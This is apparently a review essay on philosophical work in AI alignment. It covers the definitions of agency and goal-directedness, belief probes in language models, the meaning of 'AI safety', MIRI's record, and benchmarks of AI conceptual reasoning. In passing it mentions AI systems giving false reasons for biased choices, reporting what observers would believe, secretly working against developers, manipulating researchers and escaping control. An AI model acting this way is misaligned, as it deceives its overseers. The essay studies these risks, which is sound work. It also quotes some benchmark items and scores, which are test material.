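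The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese in one trial, the mouse will go to the right out of habit, whether or not it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues therefore separate what happens in a single trial from the "mechanisms" that persist across trials, such as the slipperiness of the ice and the mouse's policy. They describe both with structural equations, as Halpern and Pearl did for causes, and look for policies that depend on other mechanisms.

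The experimenter finds out what the mouse wants by cutting links between variables. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it wanted to reach the right-hand square only as a means of getting the cheese. Nothing further depends on the cheese in this model, so the cheese is the mouse's goal.

Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure correctly labels every decision and goal in a model under five assumptions, one of which is that agents always respond to a change in the best possible way. The theorem shows that the experiments can find agents that fit the definition, but not that the definition matches what people mean by "agent". The evidence on whether it matches comes from judgments about cases such as people, firms, rocks and thermostats, as in conceptual analysis.

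The definition draws heavily on Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*. We can often predict a chess computer's next move without knowing anything about its circuits by assuming that it wants to win and working out which move would help. Dennett held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues formalised a version of this idea in terms of how much assuming a goal lets us compress a description of the system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues objected that a single choice between two options is too short to compress. They added that compression depends only on actual behaviour, so a luckily placed rock may pass as an agent. They kept Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons and asked what the system would do if the reasons changed.

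Thermostats are a harder case. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The policy will not adapt once training ends, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

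This verdict is awkward for anyone who worries that a mesa-optimizer has a goal of its own. It also depends on what counts as changing a policy. A language model with frozen weights may still press the other button if it is told in its instructions that somebody has swapped the two. We could call this a new policy, or the old policy responding to a new observation. Either description could also apply to a person who reads the same note, and Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people adapt when suitably informed.

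Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether we can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about an environment it only partly observes, and the machine as solving a decision problem in that environment. They do not consider how the machine was created. In their approach, even a machine with no outputs can have "actions", though these exist only in the interpretation.

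### What the definition clears up and where it fails

Kenton and colleagues, including Tom Everitt, used their procedure to correct some earlier safety analyses. One concerned systems that recommend articles, which may push users towards extreme opinions because extreme people's clicks are easier to predict. To prevent this, Everitt and other colleagues had suggested in 2021 rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of the clicks it actually gets. Their diagram seemed to show that such a system would have no incentive to influence its users. But if engineers build the model from records of past clicks, the system still adapts to the ways in which its users can change. If people's opinions responded differently to what they read, the records would be different, and so would the model and the policy that the system learns. The original diagram fitted both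 this version and a safer one, and the difference became visible only when the mechanisms were added.

Paul Christiano pointed out a similar problem in 2019. In a common design, an "actor" takes whichever action a "critic" rates most highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. The procedure identifies both the actor and the critic as agents, and together they do influence it.

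Kenton and colleagues also described cases that their procedure gets wrong. If a person and a robot share a goal, it counts them as a single agent. It can also miss a choice that benefits an agent only because somebody else knows her policy. For example, a regular customer tips at her employer's expense. The tip cannot improve a meal she has already eaten, but the waiter serves her well because he knows she tips. The good service depends on her policy rather than on the effects of the tip, much as the million in Newcomb's problem depends on the agent's procedure. A functional decision theorist would count this dependence, so a definition based only on what an act causes favours causal decision theory over functional decision theory.

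Another objection can be adapted from Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an immense table. A machine that used a similar table, listing a policy for every way the world might work, would adapt as well as the mouse does, but we might hesitate to say that it acted for reasons. Kenton and colleagues could answer that nobody could build such a table, which is probably enough for safety purposes.

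A more ordinary difficulty is a woman who would keep her promise whatever happened. Her policy does not depend on the consequences, so keeping the promise seems not to count as a decision. We can reply that her goal is to keep the promise, and that she would act differently if keeping it required a different action. But this reply works only if the model includes a variable for whether the promise is kept. Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels depend on which variables the modeller chooses. If a model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, their procedure will label the mouse's position as its goal.

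### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to Dennett's idea of prediction and defines goal-directedness as a matter of degree. The measure is how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

Their mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. A mouse can want cheese and still make mistakes, so they compare it with models at every level of competence. Each model chooses an action with probability proportional to

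exp(β × expected value of the action).

When β is 0 the model chooses at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes. The model that predicts this mouse best also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, which requires β = log 2, using natural logarithms. A prediction scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. On average the model scores

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

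and random guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is how goal-directed the mouse is towards the cheese. A mouse that never misses gets 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues also proved that their measure has three properties they think a good measure should have. It gives zero to a system that acts at random, gives zero for any goal that the system cannot affect, and does not depend on the units in which we express value. A simple adaptation of an older method lacks the third property, because it rates the perfect mouse as more goal-directed if we count the cheese as 2 and its absence as −2. Surprisingly, MacDermott and colleagues' measure also gives 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese. They accept this because they want to know how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident, and they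 mention that a minus sign would distinguish the two mice.

They tested the measure on a simulated grid where a system has to reach a goal square without the wind blowing it over a cliff. The score fell as they mixed more random moves into the system's behaviour. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the system is pursuing the goal. When they instead let an algorithm search for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high even with a larger goal area, because the system always headed for the nearest goal squares and its behaviour was consistent with a goal of reaching only those.

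A frozen policy can score highly on this measure, although Kenton and colleagues would generally not call it an agent. Both answers can be right, because the measure concerns how a system behaves in familiar conditions, while the earlier definition concerns what would happen if conditions changed. Langosco's game-playing agent would have looked strongly directed towards the coin until somebody moved it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like those in *Discovering Agents* could help distinguish a system's real goals from goals that merely fit its usual behaviour.

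The choice of variables matters here too. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore tell us little. And if researchers overlook the variable that a system's goal concerns, its score will be misleadingly low.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies conceptual and technical problems with this definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It argues that looking for goals inside a system also raises demarcation problems. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting systems.

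Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "objectively" means. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but everyone measuring from the platform should get the same answer. MacDermott's measure is objective in that sense. Physicists can also convert one speed into the other, but there is only a partial equivalent for goals. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system affects a target only through an intermediate variable, it is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the target. A system that pursues a result next week must therefore also appear to pursue something tomorrow. This is useful when we don't know how far ahead a system is planning, but it doesn't help us choose which variables to start with.

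### When a language model's internal state counts as a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein asked what an internal state of a large language model must be like to count as a belief. Levinstein had earlier defended functional decision theory with Soares. The question matters partly because people may use such models to interview job applicants. A model might recommend a candidate because of his race and give respectable reasons that had nothing to do with its choice. If we could tell what the model believed, we might catch this.

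Some critics say that a language model cannot know anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and in the process humans came to track the truth about many things. A model might similarly track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

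Decision theorists usually infer a person's beliefs from her choices. If she would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows, she thinks rain is more likely. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can read and alter every number inside the model, which they cannot do with a person. Many use a *probe*, a separate program that looks at the model's internal state while it processes a sentence and tries to work out whether the model takes the sentence to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether a probe has found a belief:

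- **Accuracy**: on settled questions where we would expect the model to know the answer, most of what the probe finds should be true.
- **Coherence**: the beliefs should be roughly consistent, extend to combinations such as "A and B", and stay the same when we rephrase a sentence.
- **Uniformity**: the same way of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use**: the model should rely on the state, as it would on a belief, in working out what to write.

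All four criteria are matters of degree, like Carnap's. They also combine similarity to the old concept with usefulness for a new purpose. Herrmann and Levinstein wanted a state that could "fruitfully play the role of belief", both in the model's workings and for the people studying the model.

They require accuracy because a model's beliefs should help explain why it performs so well. They also appeal to Donald Davidson, who argued that we can interpret a stranger's language only if we assume most of what she believes is true, starting with obvious matters such as whether it is raining. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training, which is closer to David Lewis's view. But reasonableness is much harder to test, and they thought it explained success less well.

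An earlier experiment by the same two philosophers shows that accuracy alone is not enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

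Coherence has the advantage that we can test it without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should be confident that it is either even or odd. Collin Burns and colleagues used a coherence condition to look for beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein object that many properties other than truth meet this condition nearly as well, such as being believed by most Westerners.

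Uniformity has the least support in ordinary thinking about belief. On many philosophical accounts, a person can have beliefs without having any particular kind of internal state. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge departing from these accounts for practical reasons. If we had to look for the belief in a different place inside the model for every sentence, we could not check the model on questions where we don't already know the answer. There is weak evidence that models fail this standard. In 2023 Sam Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false statements about cities was different for positive and negative sentences. A model that tracks the truth in this piecemeal way would have beliefs in some sense, but no single state we could call its belief. Herrmann and Levinstein add that better methods might reveal an underlying uniformity.

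Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by altering that state and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If we push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that state. Marks and Tegmark tried such interventions on models that had to judge whether statements were true. More general tests are difficult because how a model uses a belief depends on its goals, and a true belief can help it deceive as well as inform.

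A state could still do well on all four standards without tracking the truth, for example by representing what a well-informed person would believe. Such a state would be accurate on settled questions, fairly coherent, much the same across subjects, and very useful for predicting what people write. Christiano's group described this failure in the case of the diamond, where the system reports whatever somebody watching the cameras would think. To distinguish such a state from one that tracks the truth, researchers need cases where the model has evidence that people lack. The standards do not supply these cases, but they show why a high score on settled questions should not reassure anyone. Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether any model has a state that meets their standards, and thought that if none does, it would not be very helpful to speak of a model's beliefs.

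### Redesigning "AI safety"

Herrmann and Levinstein compared their standards with the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's earlier standards for when a language model represents a grammatical property. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) later asked which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, and called their method conceptual engineering. They proposed that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.

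Harding and Kirk-Giannini draw on definitions, mission statements and research practice. They use Haslanger's distinction between a *manifest* concept, which people take themselves to be applying, and an *operative* one, which determines how they apply a word in practice. Many researchers would agree that AI safety is about preventing harm, yet they often treat work on biased algorithms, misinformation or privacy as something else. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that, in practice, some people restrict the field to catastrophes from future systems, and others treat it as a branch of safety engineering.

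They judge the three concepts by two purposes. A concept of AI safety should explain what unites the research that everyone already places in the field, and it should help to reduce harm. The first purpose also guards against changing the subject, since a definition that left out most of the familiar work would fail it. They argue that the catastrophic concept serves this purpose badly because much technical work has no special connection with catastrophe. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because both were in its training text. The engineering concept would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, which has been central to the field.

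For the second purpose, they compare three imaginary research communities. One funds whatever work it expects to reduce harm most, another considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering. They expect the first to do best, and conclude that researchers on social and catastrophic harms should publish in the same places and that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

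The proposal does not make every moral question about AI a safety question. Work on who may legitimately hold power over others, or on how AI might improve political representation, need not aim at reducing harm. But because the proposal defines safety work by its aim, it can classify identical work differently. If two researchers run the same experiment on how a network stores facts, one to make it safer and the other out of curiosity, only the first is doing AI safety under the proposal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a similar complaint about the catastrophic concept, under which two teams could do the same work and only the one that mentioned future systems would qualify.

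Harding and Kirk-Giannini also consider the worry that a broader field would neglect catastrophes. They answer that work on catastrophes would still get priority if it reduced harm most, although they suspect it wouldn't. Somebody who thinks human extinction is likely could therefore accept their definition and reject their priorities. She might still doubt the comparison of the three communities, because the first does best largely by stipulation. A real company that adopted the broad definition could cite its work on rude chatbots as proof that it took safety seriously. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry about companies using the word "safety" this way, but only under the narrower concepts.

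Others would rather replace the term "AI safety". *The Difference Between AI Safety and Responsible AI*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, also calls for an end to harmful uses such as sexual deepfakes and misinformation, but it recommends the name "responsible AI" on the grounds that language shapes thought. The letter was not a reply to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who would keep the old term.

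Either choice may be hard to sustain. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a blog post by an AI researcher, describes a colleague who said he did alignment and not "that crazy safety stuff". The writer thought that five years earlier he might have said the opposite. This is one anecdote, but anyone who redesigns "AI safety" has to account for such changes in usage.

### What each side gains

Alignment researchers gain most clearly from stating their criteria before they trust a method. Azaria and Mitchell's probes met the criterion of accuracy, but a coherence criterion would have given a reason to test them on negated sentences too. Alignment researchers can write such criteria themselves, as MacDermott and colleagues did, but Herrmann and Levinstein could draw on decades of philosophical work about what beliefs are for.

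Philosophers' habit of looking for counterexamples seems to matter more here than their existing stock of them. Rocks and thermostats helped Kenton and colleagues explain their definition and criticise Orseau's. But experiments on negated sentences revealed the problems with the probes, and Kenton and colleagues found their hardest cases by working through models.

Only Harding and Kirk-Giannini explicitly checked whether they were changing the subject. The work on agents would benefit from the same check, because showing that a system's training process is an agent doesn't answer whether the trained system is one.

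Philosophers gain definitions whose consequences they can calculate. MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a formula, which implies that a mouse fleeing the cheese is as goal-directed as one pursuing it, and that nearly anything can have the goal of doing what it does. A philosopher could have noticed both implications without the formula, but a calculation makes them harder to overlook.

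Language models also give philosophers something to experiment on. Nobody can switch one of a person's beliefs from true to false and see which of her decisions change, but researchers can at least attempt this with a language model. The results bear on whether a single internal state plays the role of belief in these models, though a person's beliefs may work quite differently. For "AI safety" there is nothing comparable to compute or probe, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini's prediction could be roughly tested if some companies merged their ethics and safety teams and others did not.

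## How anyone could tell that a confusion has been removed

Someone who no longer feels confused about a topic may have understood it, or may only have stopped noticing the difficulty. Yudkowsky, Soares, Shimi and Carnap each proposed a way to judge whether work on a concept has succeeded, and conceptual analysts look for counterexamples. But people have passed each of these tests with theories that turned out to be false.

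### False theories that would have passed

To check whether a confusion was gone, Yudkowsky asked whether the question still felt open once somebody had explained why people ask it. In the early twentieth century, John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, dismissed talk of mental images, and many psychologists who followed him saw nothing to investigate. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both showed the same solid object from different angles. People took about a second longer for every 60 degrees between the two views, as if they were turning an image in their heads. Psychologists still argue about what such an image is, but these results showed that there was something to investigate.

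As a safeguard, Yudkowsky also wanted the mental process written out in detail. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood things like zips and flush toilets, then had them explain step by step how these work. Afterwards people rated their understanding lower. Writing out a mechanism therefore exposes some false clarity, but it does not reveal the error when the mechanism is complete but wrong.

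Soares wanted people to stop talking nonsense and to be able to pass their clarity on. People can do both and still be wrong. Eighteenth-century chemists taught that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and that a candle goes out under a jar because the air can hold no more of it. Students learned this easily and could apply it to new cases, but Antoine Lavoisier showed that burning takes oxygen out of the air. Soares might answer that these chemists were mistaken, not confused. That seems fair, but developers who spoke coherently about an AI system and were wrong about it would not be safe either.

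Soares also cited outsiders' reactions as evidence. He thought machine learning researchers began to take AI risk seriously only after its main advocates had become less confused, because respectable scientists "can smell nonsense". But AI systems also improved a great deal over the same years, which might have changed the researchers' minds anyway.

For Shimi, a handle has to help with the application. This is a good test only if people can find out whether the application succeeded. Doctors once bled patients with fevers to correct an imbalance of fluids, and many of the patients got better, as people with fevers often do anyway. To learn that bleeding didn't help, doctors had to compare similar patients who had received different treatment. Developers trying to align an AI system smarter than they are may find out too late whether they succeeded. Shimi also allowed curiosity as an application,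 and there a researcher can only ask whether she feels satisfied, which is Yudkowsky's test again.

A definition can survive counterexamples because nobody recognises them. In 1948 Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. The case works against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief much as Gettier's cases do, but Russell used it only to show that a true belief need not be knowledge, and philosophers abandoned the definition only after Gettier wrote. Defenders of a theory can also accept a result that critics offer as a counterexample, as defenders of functional decision theory do when they choose the box with the bomb.

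Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness can also give a false positive. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are rings and knots in a fluid that fills all space. Peter Guthrie Tait began classifying knots in the hope of learning about the elements. There is no such fluid, but mathematicians have been proving theorems about knots ever since. Similarly, a theorem about logical inductors is a lasting piece of mathematics whether or not the concept of a logical inductor describes good reasoning.

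A confident school of thought could pass any of these tests and still be wrong, most easily the tests that its own members judge. Suppose three people check an argument, and each has a 20% chance of missing its flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of them miss it is about 10%. If they all learned the subject from the same essays and would miss the same flaws, the chance is 20%, the same as for a single reviewer, and adding more reviewers of the same kind does not lower it.

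A test of whether a confusion has been removed is harder to pass when the result does not depend on the school's own judgment. Turing and Church arrived at equivalent definitions of computability from different starting points. Lavoisier could weigh what went into a reaction and what came out. Agent foundations has some mathematical results, with proofs that a hostile mathematician could check, but very few empirical checks like Lavoisier's.

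### What the research was supposed to achieve

Anyone who wants to judge deconfusion by its application has to know what the application is. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found that supporters and critics of MIRI's work had different applications in mind, often without saying so. "Highly reliable agent designs" is another name for much of agent foundations. Rice and Manheim separated four arguments for it:

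- **Incidental utility.** The research teaches people something relevant to safety. Wei Dai, for example, thought that decision theory could help them understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures in AI systems. This needs only some useful result, so it gives no reason to prefer the research to other safety work.
- **Deconfusion.** Nobody can align advanced AI while people are so confused about agency, and becoming less confused will help them to avoid, notice and fix problems. For this to work, an imprecise theory, or clearer thinking with no final theory at all, must be enough to help.
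- **Precise specification.** Researchers will find a theory of rationality so exact that they can build an agent from the ground up and know how it reasons. Such a theory must exist, somebody must find it, and it must be usable in a real system.
- **Prediction.** Researchers will find a theory so exact that it tells them roughly what any agent will do, including one that engineers have trained by methods nobody understands.

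A theory must cover at least one advanced AI system to allow precise specification, and all of them to allow prediction. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build two or more further levels on top of it. They compare this to economists' attempt to get from one person's preferences to a theory of markets, and from there to inflation and recessions. A rough theory may be useful only for the next level up.

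Several critics doubt that the theory MIRI wanted would help align real AI systems. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected MIRI's theories to stay too imprecise to help with alignment. Paul Christiano suspected that the details of good reasoning are messy. Daniel Dewey, who assessed MIRI's work for the funder Open Philanthropy, pointed out that Solomonoff induction is already exact and does not seem to have been useful in real AI systems. Richard Ngo objected instead that safety work on machine learning also removes confusion. Dai worried that this research might speed up AI development more than it helped with safety, which was one of his reasons for giving up decision theory.

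Rice and Manheim also put the arguments into a logical formula, in which the research is promising if AI safety matters, safety work on machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the arguments from deconfusion, precise specification or prediction is sound. A critic therefore has to answer all three arguments. Some critics seem to have argued against the aim of prediction, which apparently nobody at MIRI had claimed, although John Wentworth, an independent researcher, did pursue it. The formula treats finding a predictive theory as enough, but Rice and Manheim themselves note that a critic could accept such a theory and deny that it would help with alignment.

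The arguments also differ in how easily anyone could tell that the research had failed. A predictive theory fails if an agent does something it ruled out, and a precise specification fails if nobody can build an agent from it. Under the deconfusion argument, researchers could finish with no theory and still say they had succeeded, because they now thought more clearly. Abram Demski gave this kind of reason for working on agent foundations. He did not believe there was a "true rationality" to discover, but he was still confused and thought safety work nearly hopeless in that state. Other people have to rely heavily on the researchers' own judgment to tell whether such work has succeeded.

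### MIRI's judgment of its own progress

Soares admitted in 2018 that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments. He thought his colleagues could still judge that progress, because they had long-term models of which short-term achievements were signs of progress.

Soares's update announced new research that MIRI had begun in 2017. Engineers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a system. MIRI wanted a different foundation that would make a system's reasoning transparent from the start. Soares wrote that nobody involved expected this research "to die soon", and that some hoped it might help them attack the whole list of basic alignment problems. MIRI kept the technical details private, so outsiders could not test whether MIRI could pass its clarity on to them.

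A year later MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI's Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory behind it was wrong. They had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon they thought very powerful AI might arrive.

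This verdict did not cover agent foundations as a whole. The same update praised two public lines of work by MIRI researchers. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without taking the boundary between an agent and its surroundings for granted. The other was Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering.

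By 2024, however, MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of all its research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, so they wanted governments to agree to halt work on AI smarter than people. They also judged that nobody, including MIRI, had made much technical progress compared with what was needed.

A research programme with a deadline can fail even if its method is sound. Mathematicians in 1700 would probably have failed to clear up infinity in twenty years, but that would not have shown that Cantor's kind of work was a mistake. But a defender can blame almost any failure on lack of time. Evidence against the method itself would be that concepts researchers thought they had made clear keep turning out to be confused, or that people who ignore those concepts do just as well at making AI systems safe.

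MIRI's record is better evidence on the narrower question of how well researchers can tell whether their own deconfusion work is going well. In 2018 MIRI's researchers were excited about the pattern of their progress, and two years later their leaders had given up on the project. This is only one case, and most speculative research fails. To MIRI's credit, its leaders announced the failure, whereas a group that relied only on its own sense of clarity might have carried on.

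### Agreement among philosophers

Philosophers have had much longer than MIRI to show that careful work on concepts gets results. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), Chalmers argued that they have converged on the truth about their big questions, such as free will or the relation of mind and body, far less than scientists have on theirs. He reasoned that if most philosophers had found the true answers, they would agree with one another, and they don't. Mathematicians, by contrast, have settled many of the problems that David Hilbert listed in 1900.

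The PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020 show little change in philosophers' views, though eleven years is a short time in philosophy. In both, 59% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier events determine what they do. Support for physicalism about the mind fell from 56% to 52%, and support for moral realism rose from 56% to 62%. The second survey covered a wider range of philosophy departments, so even these small changes may partly reflect who answered.

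Chalmers's main explanation is that philosophical arguments seldom force an opponent to give in, because she can usually reject a premise without much difficulty. A physicist who rejects a measurement, by contrast, has to explain why other laboratories keep getting the same figure. Philosophers do agree on some smaller points, often negative ones, such as that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. Philosophy's record also looks worse than it is because questions tend to leave the field once people learn how to answer them. Physics, psychology and much of logic began as philosophy. Muehlhauser's path from philosophy to mathematics and engineering describes the same process, and on that view agent foundations would stop looking like philosophy as it succeeded.

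Agreement is an imperfect measure of progress. Most specialists in decision theory take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, while the LessWrong writers who developed functional decision theory take one. Each group could cite its own agreement as a sign that its members were no longer confused, and at least one group would be wrong.

### Carlsmith on work that nobody can easily check

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, uses the term "conceptual research" for work that people cannot easily evaluate by experiment or formal proof. Deconfusion is mostly work of this kind. Carlsmith expects alignment to need a good deal of conceptual research, and he hopes AI systems can do much of it.

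In an earlier essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith compared much of alignment research to biology or physics, where people have a decent record of telling good work from bad. He was more worried about the part that resembles philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where their record is worse. In a talk in April 2025, he therefore proposed that researchers first automate the alignment research they can check with experiments and formal methods, then use the results to help automate conceptual research.

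In his later essay on philosophy, Carlsmith argues that philosophy is harder to check than other conceptual research. In 2025, nobody could check a forecast about the AI of 2027, but people could check the forecaster's record on questions that events had already settled. Philosophers never get this kind of feedback, least of all in ethics. They can find out that a consensus has formed, but that doesn't show that the consensus is correct.

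There may be no correct answer to find. Carlsmith compares the familiar uses of a concept to an AI system's training examples, and philosophy to extending the concept to cases unlike those examples. People's existing moral practices may not settle whether it is all right to use pigs in medical experiments, for instance, and different ways of refining those practices may give different verdicts. People can still care a great deal about which way an AI system follows, because one of those ways is their own. Carlsmith therefore asks for AI systems that do "human-like philosophy", though he admits that humans disagree about what that is. If he is right, two groups could each clear up a confusion about the same concept and end up with different concepts, as Cantor and the inventors of numerosities did.

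Carlsmith does not conclude that anyone must settle philosophy before building advanced AI. He would start with AI systems that avoid obviously bad behaviour, such as killing people or escaping their developers' control, and leave the subtler questions until those systems can help. Most of the behaviour he fears is easy to recognise as bad, and borderline cases often matter less. For example, someone who values life need not care much whether a self-copying pattern on a computer counts as alive.

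He makes an exception for manipulation. A system far better than people at persuasion will influence everyone it works with, including researchers who ask for its help with philosophy. They can't rely on that help until the system has a good concept of manipulation. Human practice offers limited guidance because it developed among people of roughly equal powers.

His order of work also depends on people noticing when the help is bad. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that such help could be bad even if the AI systems are not trying to deceive anybody. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as estimating how likely it is that the next AI system is secretly working against its developers. If researchers train or select AI assistants by human approval,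 the assistants may produce convincing reports that contain the errors people overlook. Collecting more reports would not correct a mistake that they all share, as with the three reviewers who learned from the same essays.

### Testing AI systems on conceptual work

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems do conceptual analysis. For *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of twenty concepts, such as "friend", "weed" and "to lie". One copy of a language model proposed a counterexample to each definition, another repaired the definition, and the process repeated.

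Five people with philosophical training or experience of the project, including Drucker and Mahowald, judged 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had produced in early rounds. On average they accepted 32%, while the same model, acting as a judge, accepted 60%. Everyone accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to "a game is an activity done for fun". The model also offered children's make-believe without fixed rules as an example of a game. It accepted this case as a judge, but four of the five people said it was not a game. The human judges often disagreed with each other too, so there was no settled standard for the model to depart from.

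In longer runs, three other models took turns for 50 rounds:

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the definition | 11 words | 95 words |
| Counterexamples judged valid | 48% | 9% |
| Conciseness, out of 5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |

The definitions' accuracy, as rated by Opus 4.5, rose a little in the first two rounds and then stopped improving. The definitions grew mostly by adding special cases. The share of valid counterexamples fell because the models had largely run out of good objections, so the fall doesn't show that the definitions were becoming very good. Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the same game, and newer models may play it better.

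Judging arguments may be easier than defining concepts. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, point out that few large philosophical debates have ever ended, yet both sides often agree about which arguments are important. They therefore collected short statements of positions, with criticisms of each, and rated the criticisms from 0 to 1 for centrality, strength, correctness, clarity and overall quality.

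One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only describes what she believes and would be true even if she were wrong. Claude Opus 4 rated the objection's strength at 0.9. Another critic objects that the second premise implies a moral claim, that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same three raters gave this objection 0.95, 1 and 1.

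By August 2026 the group had 1,461 criticisms of 560 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* combines this test with two others into a single score. One of the two checks whether a model's answers are consistent, for example whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The other has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which somebody has predicted what the model will do, or in which it faces near copies of itself. The rated arguments count for 60% of the index and each of the other tests for 20%.

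A model that guessed at random would score 0. Epoch AI, which publishes results from the rated arguments, explains that a model's score on them is the correlation between its overall ratings and the human ones, multiplied by 100. Because the human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues expect even an ideal model to get only about 85 on this part. With full marks on the others, the highest realistic index would be

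0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

On 10 August 2026 the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, and scores had been rising roughly linearly since late 2024. Two of the six people who built the index work at Anthropic, which makes Claude Opus 5.

The index seems better than asking whether an AI system's philosophy sounds convincing, but each part of it measures something less than correctness. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a model might score higher by learning her taste. To guard against individual quirks, four to six people rated about 50 arguments independently and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. People agreed with each other more than they agreed with models. But an error that all the raters shared would count as a correct answer. In the earlier version of the dataset, a model could also have done fairly well by noticing style, because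 criticisms written by other models were usually weak and the group's own long ones were nearly always strong.

Consistency is an even weaker standard, since a person can be consistent about phlogiston, which doesn't exist. Claude Fable 5 already got 98% of the decision theory questions right. The index excludes a further 130 questions, which Cooper and colleagues used to measure a model's attitudes towards such decisions. A model could therefore get full marks whether it preferred to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem.
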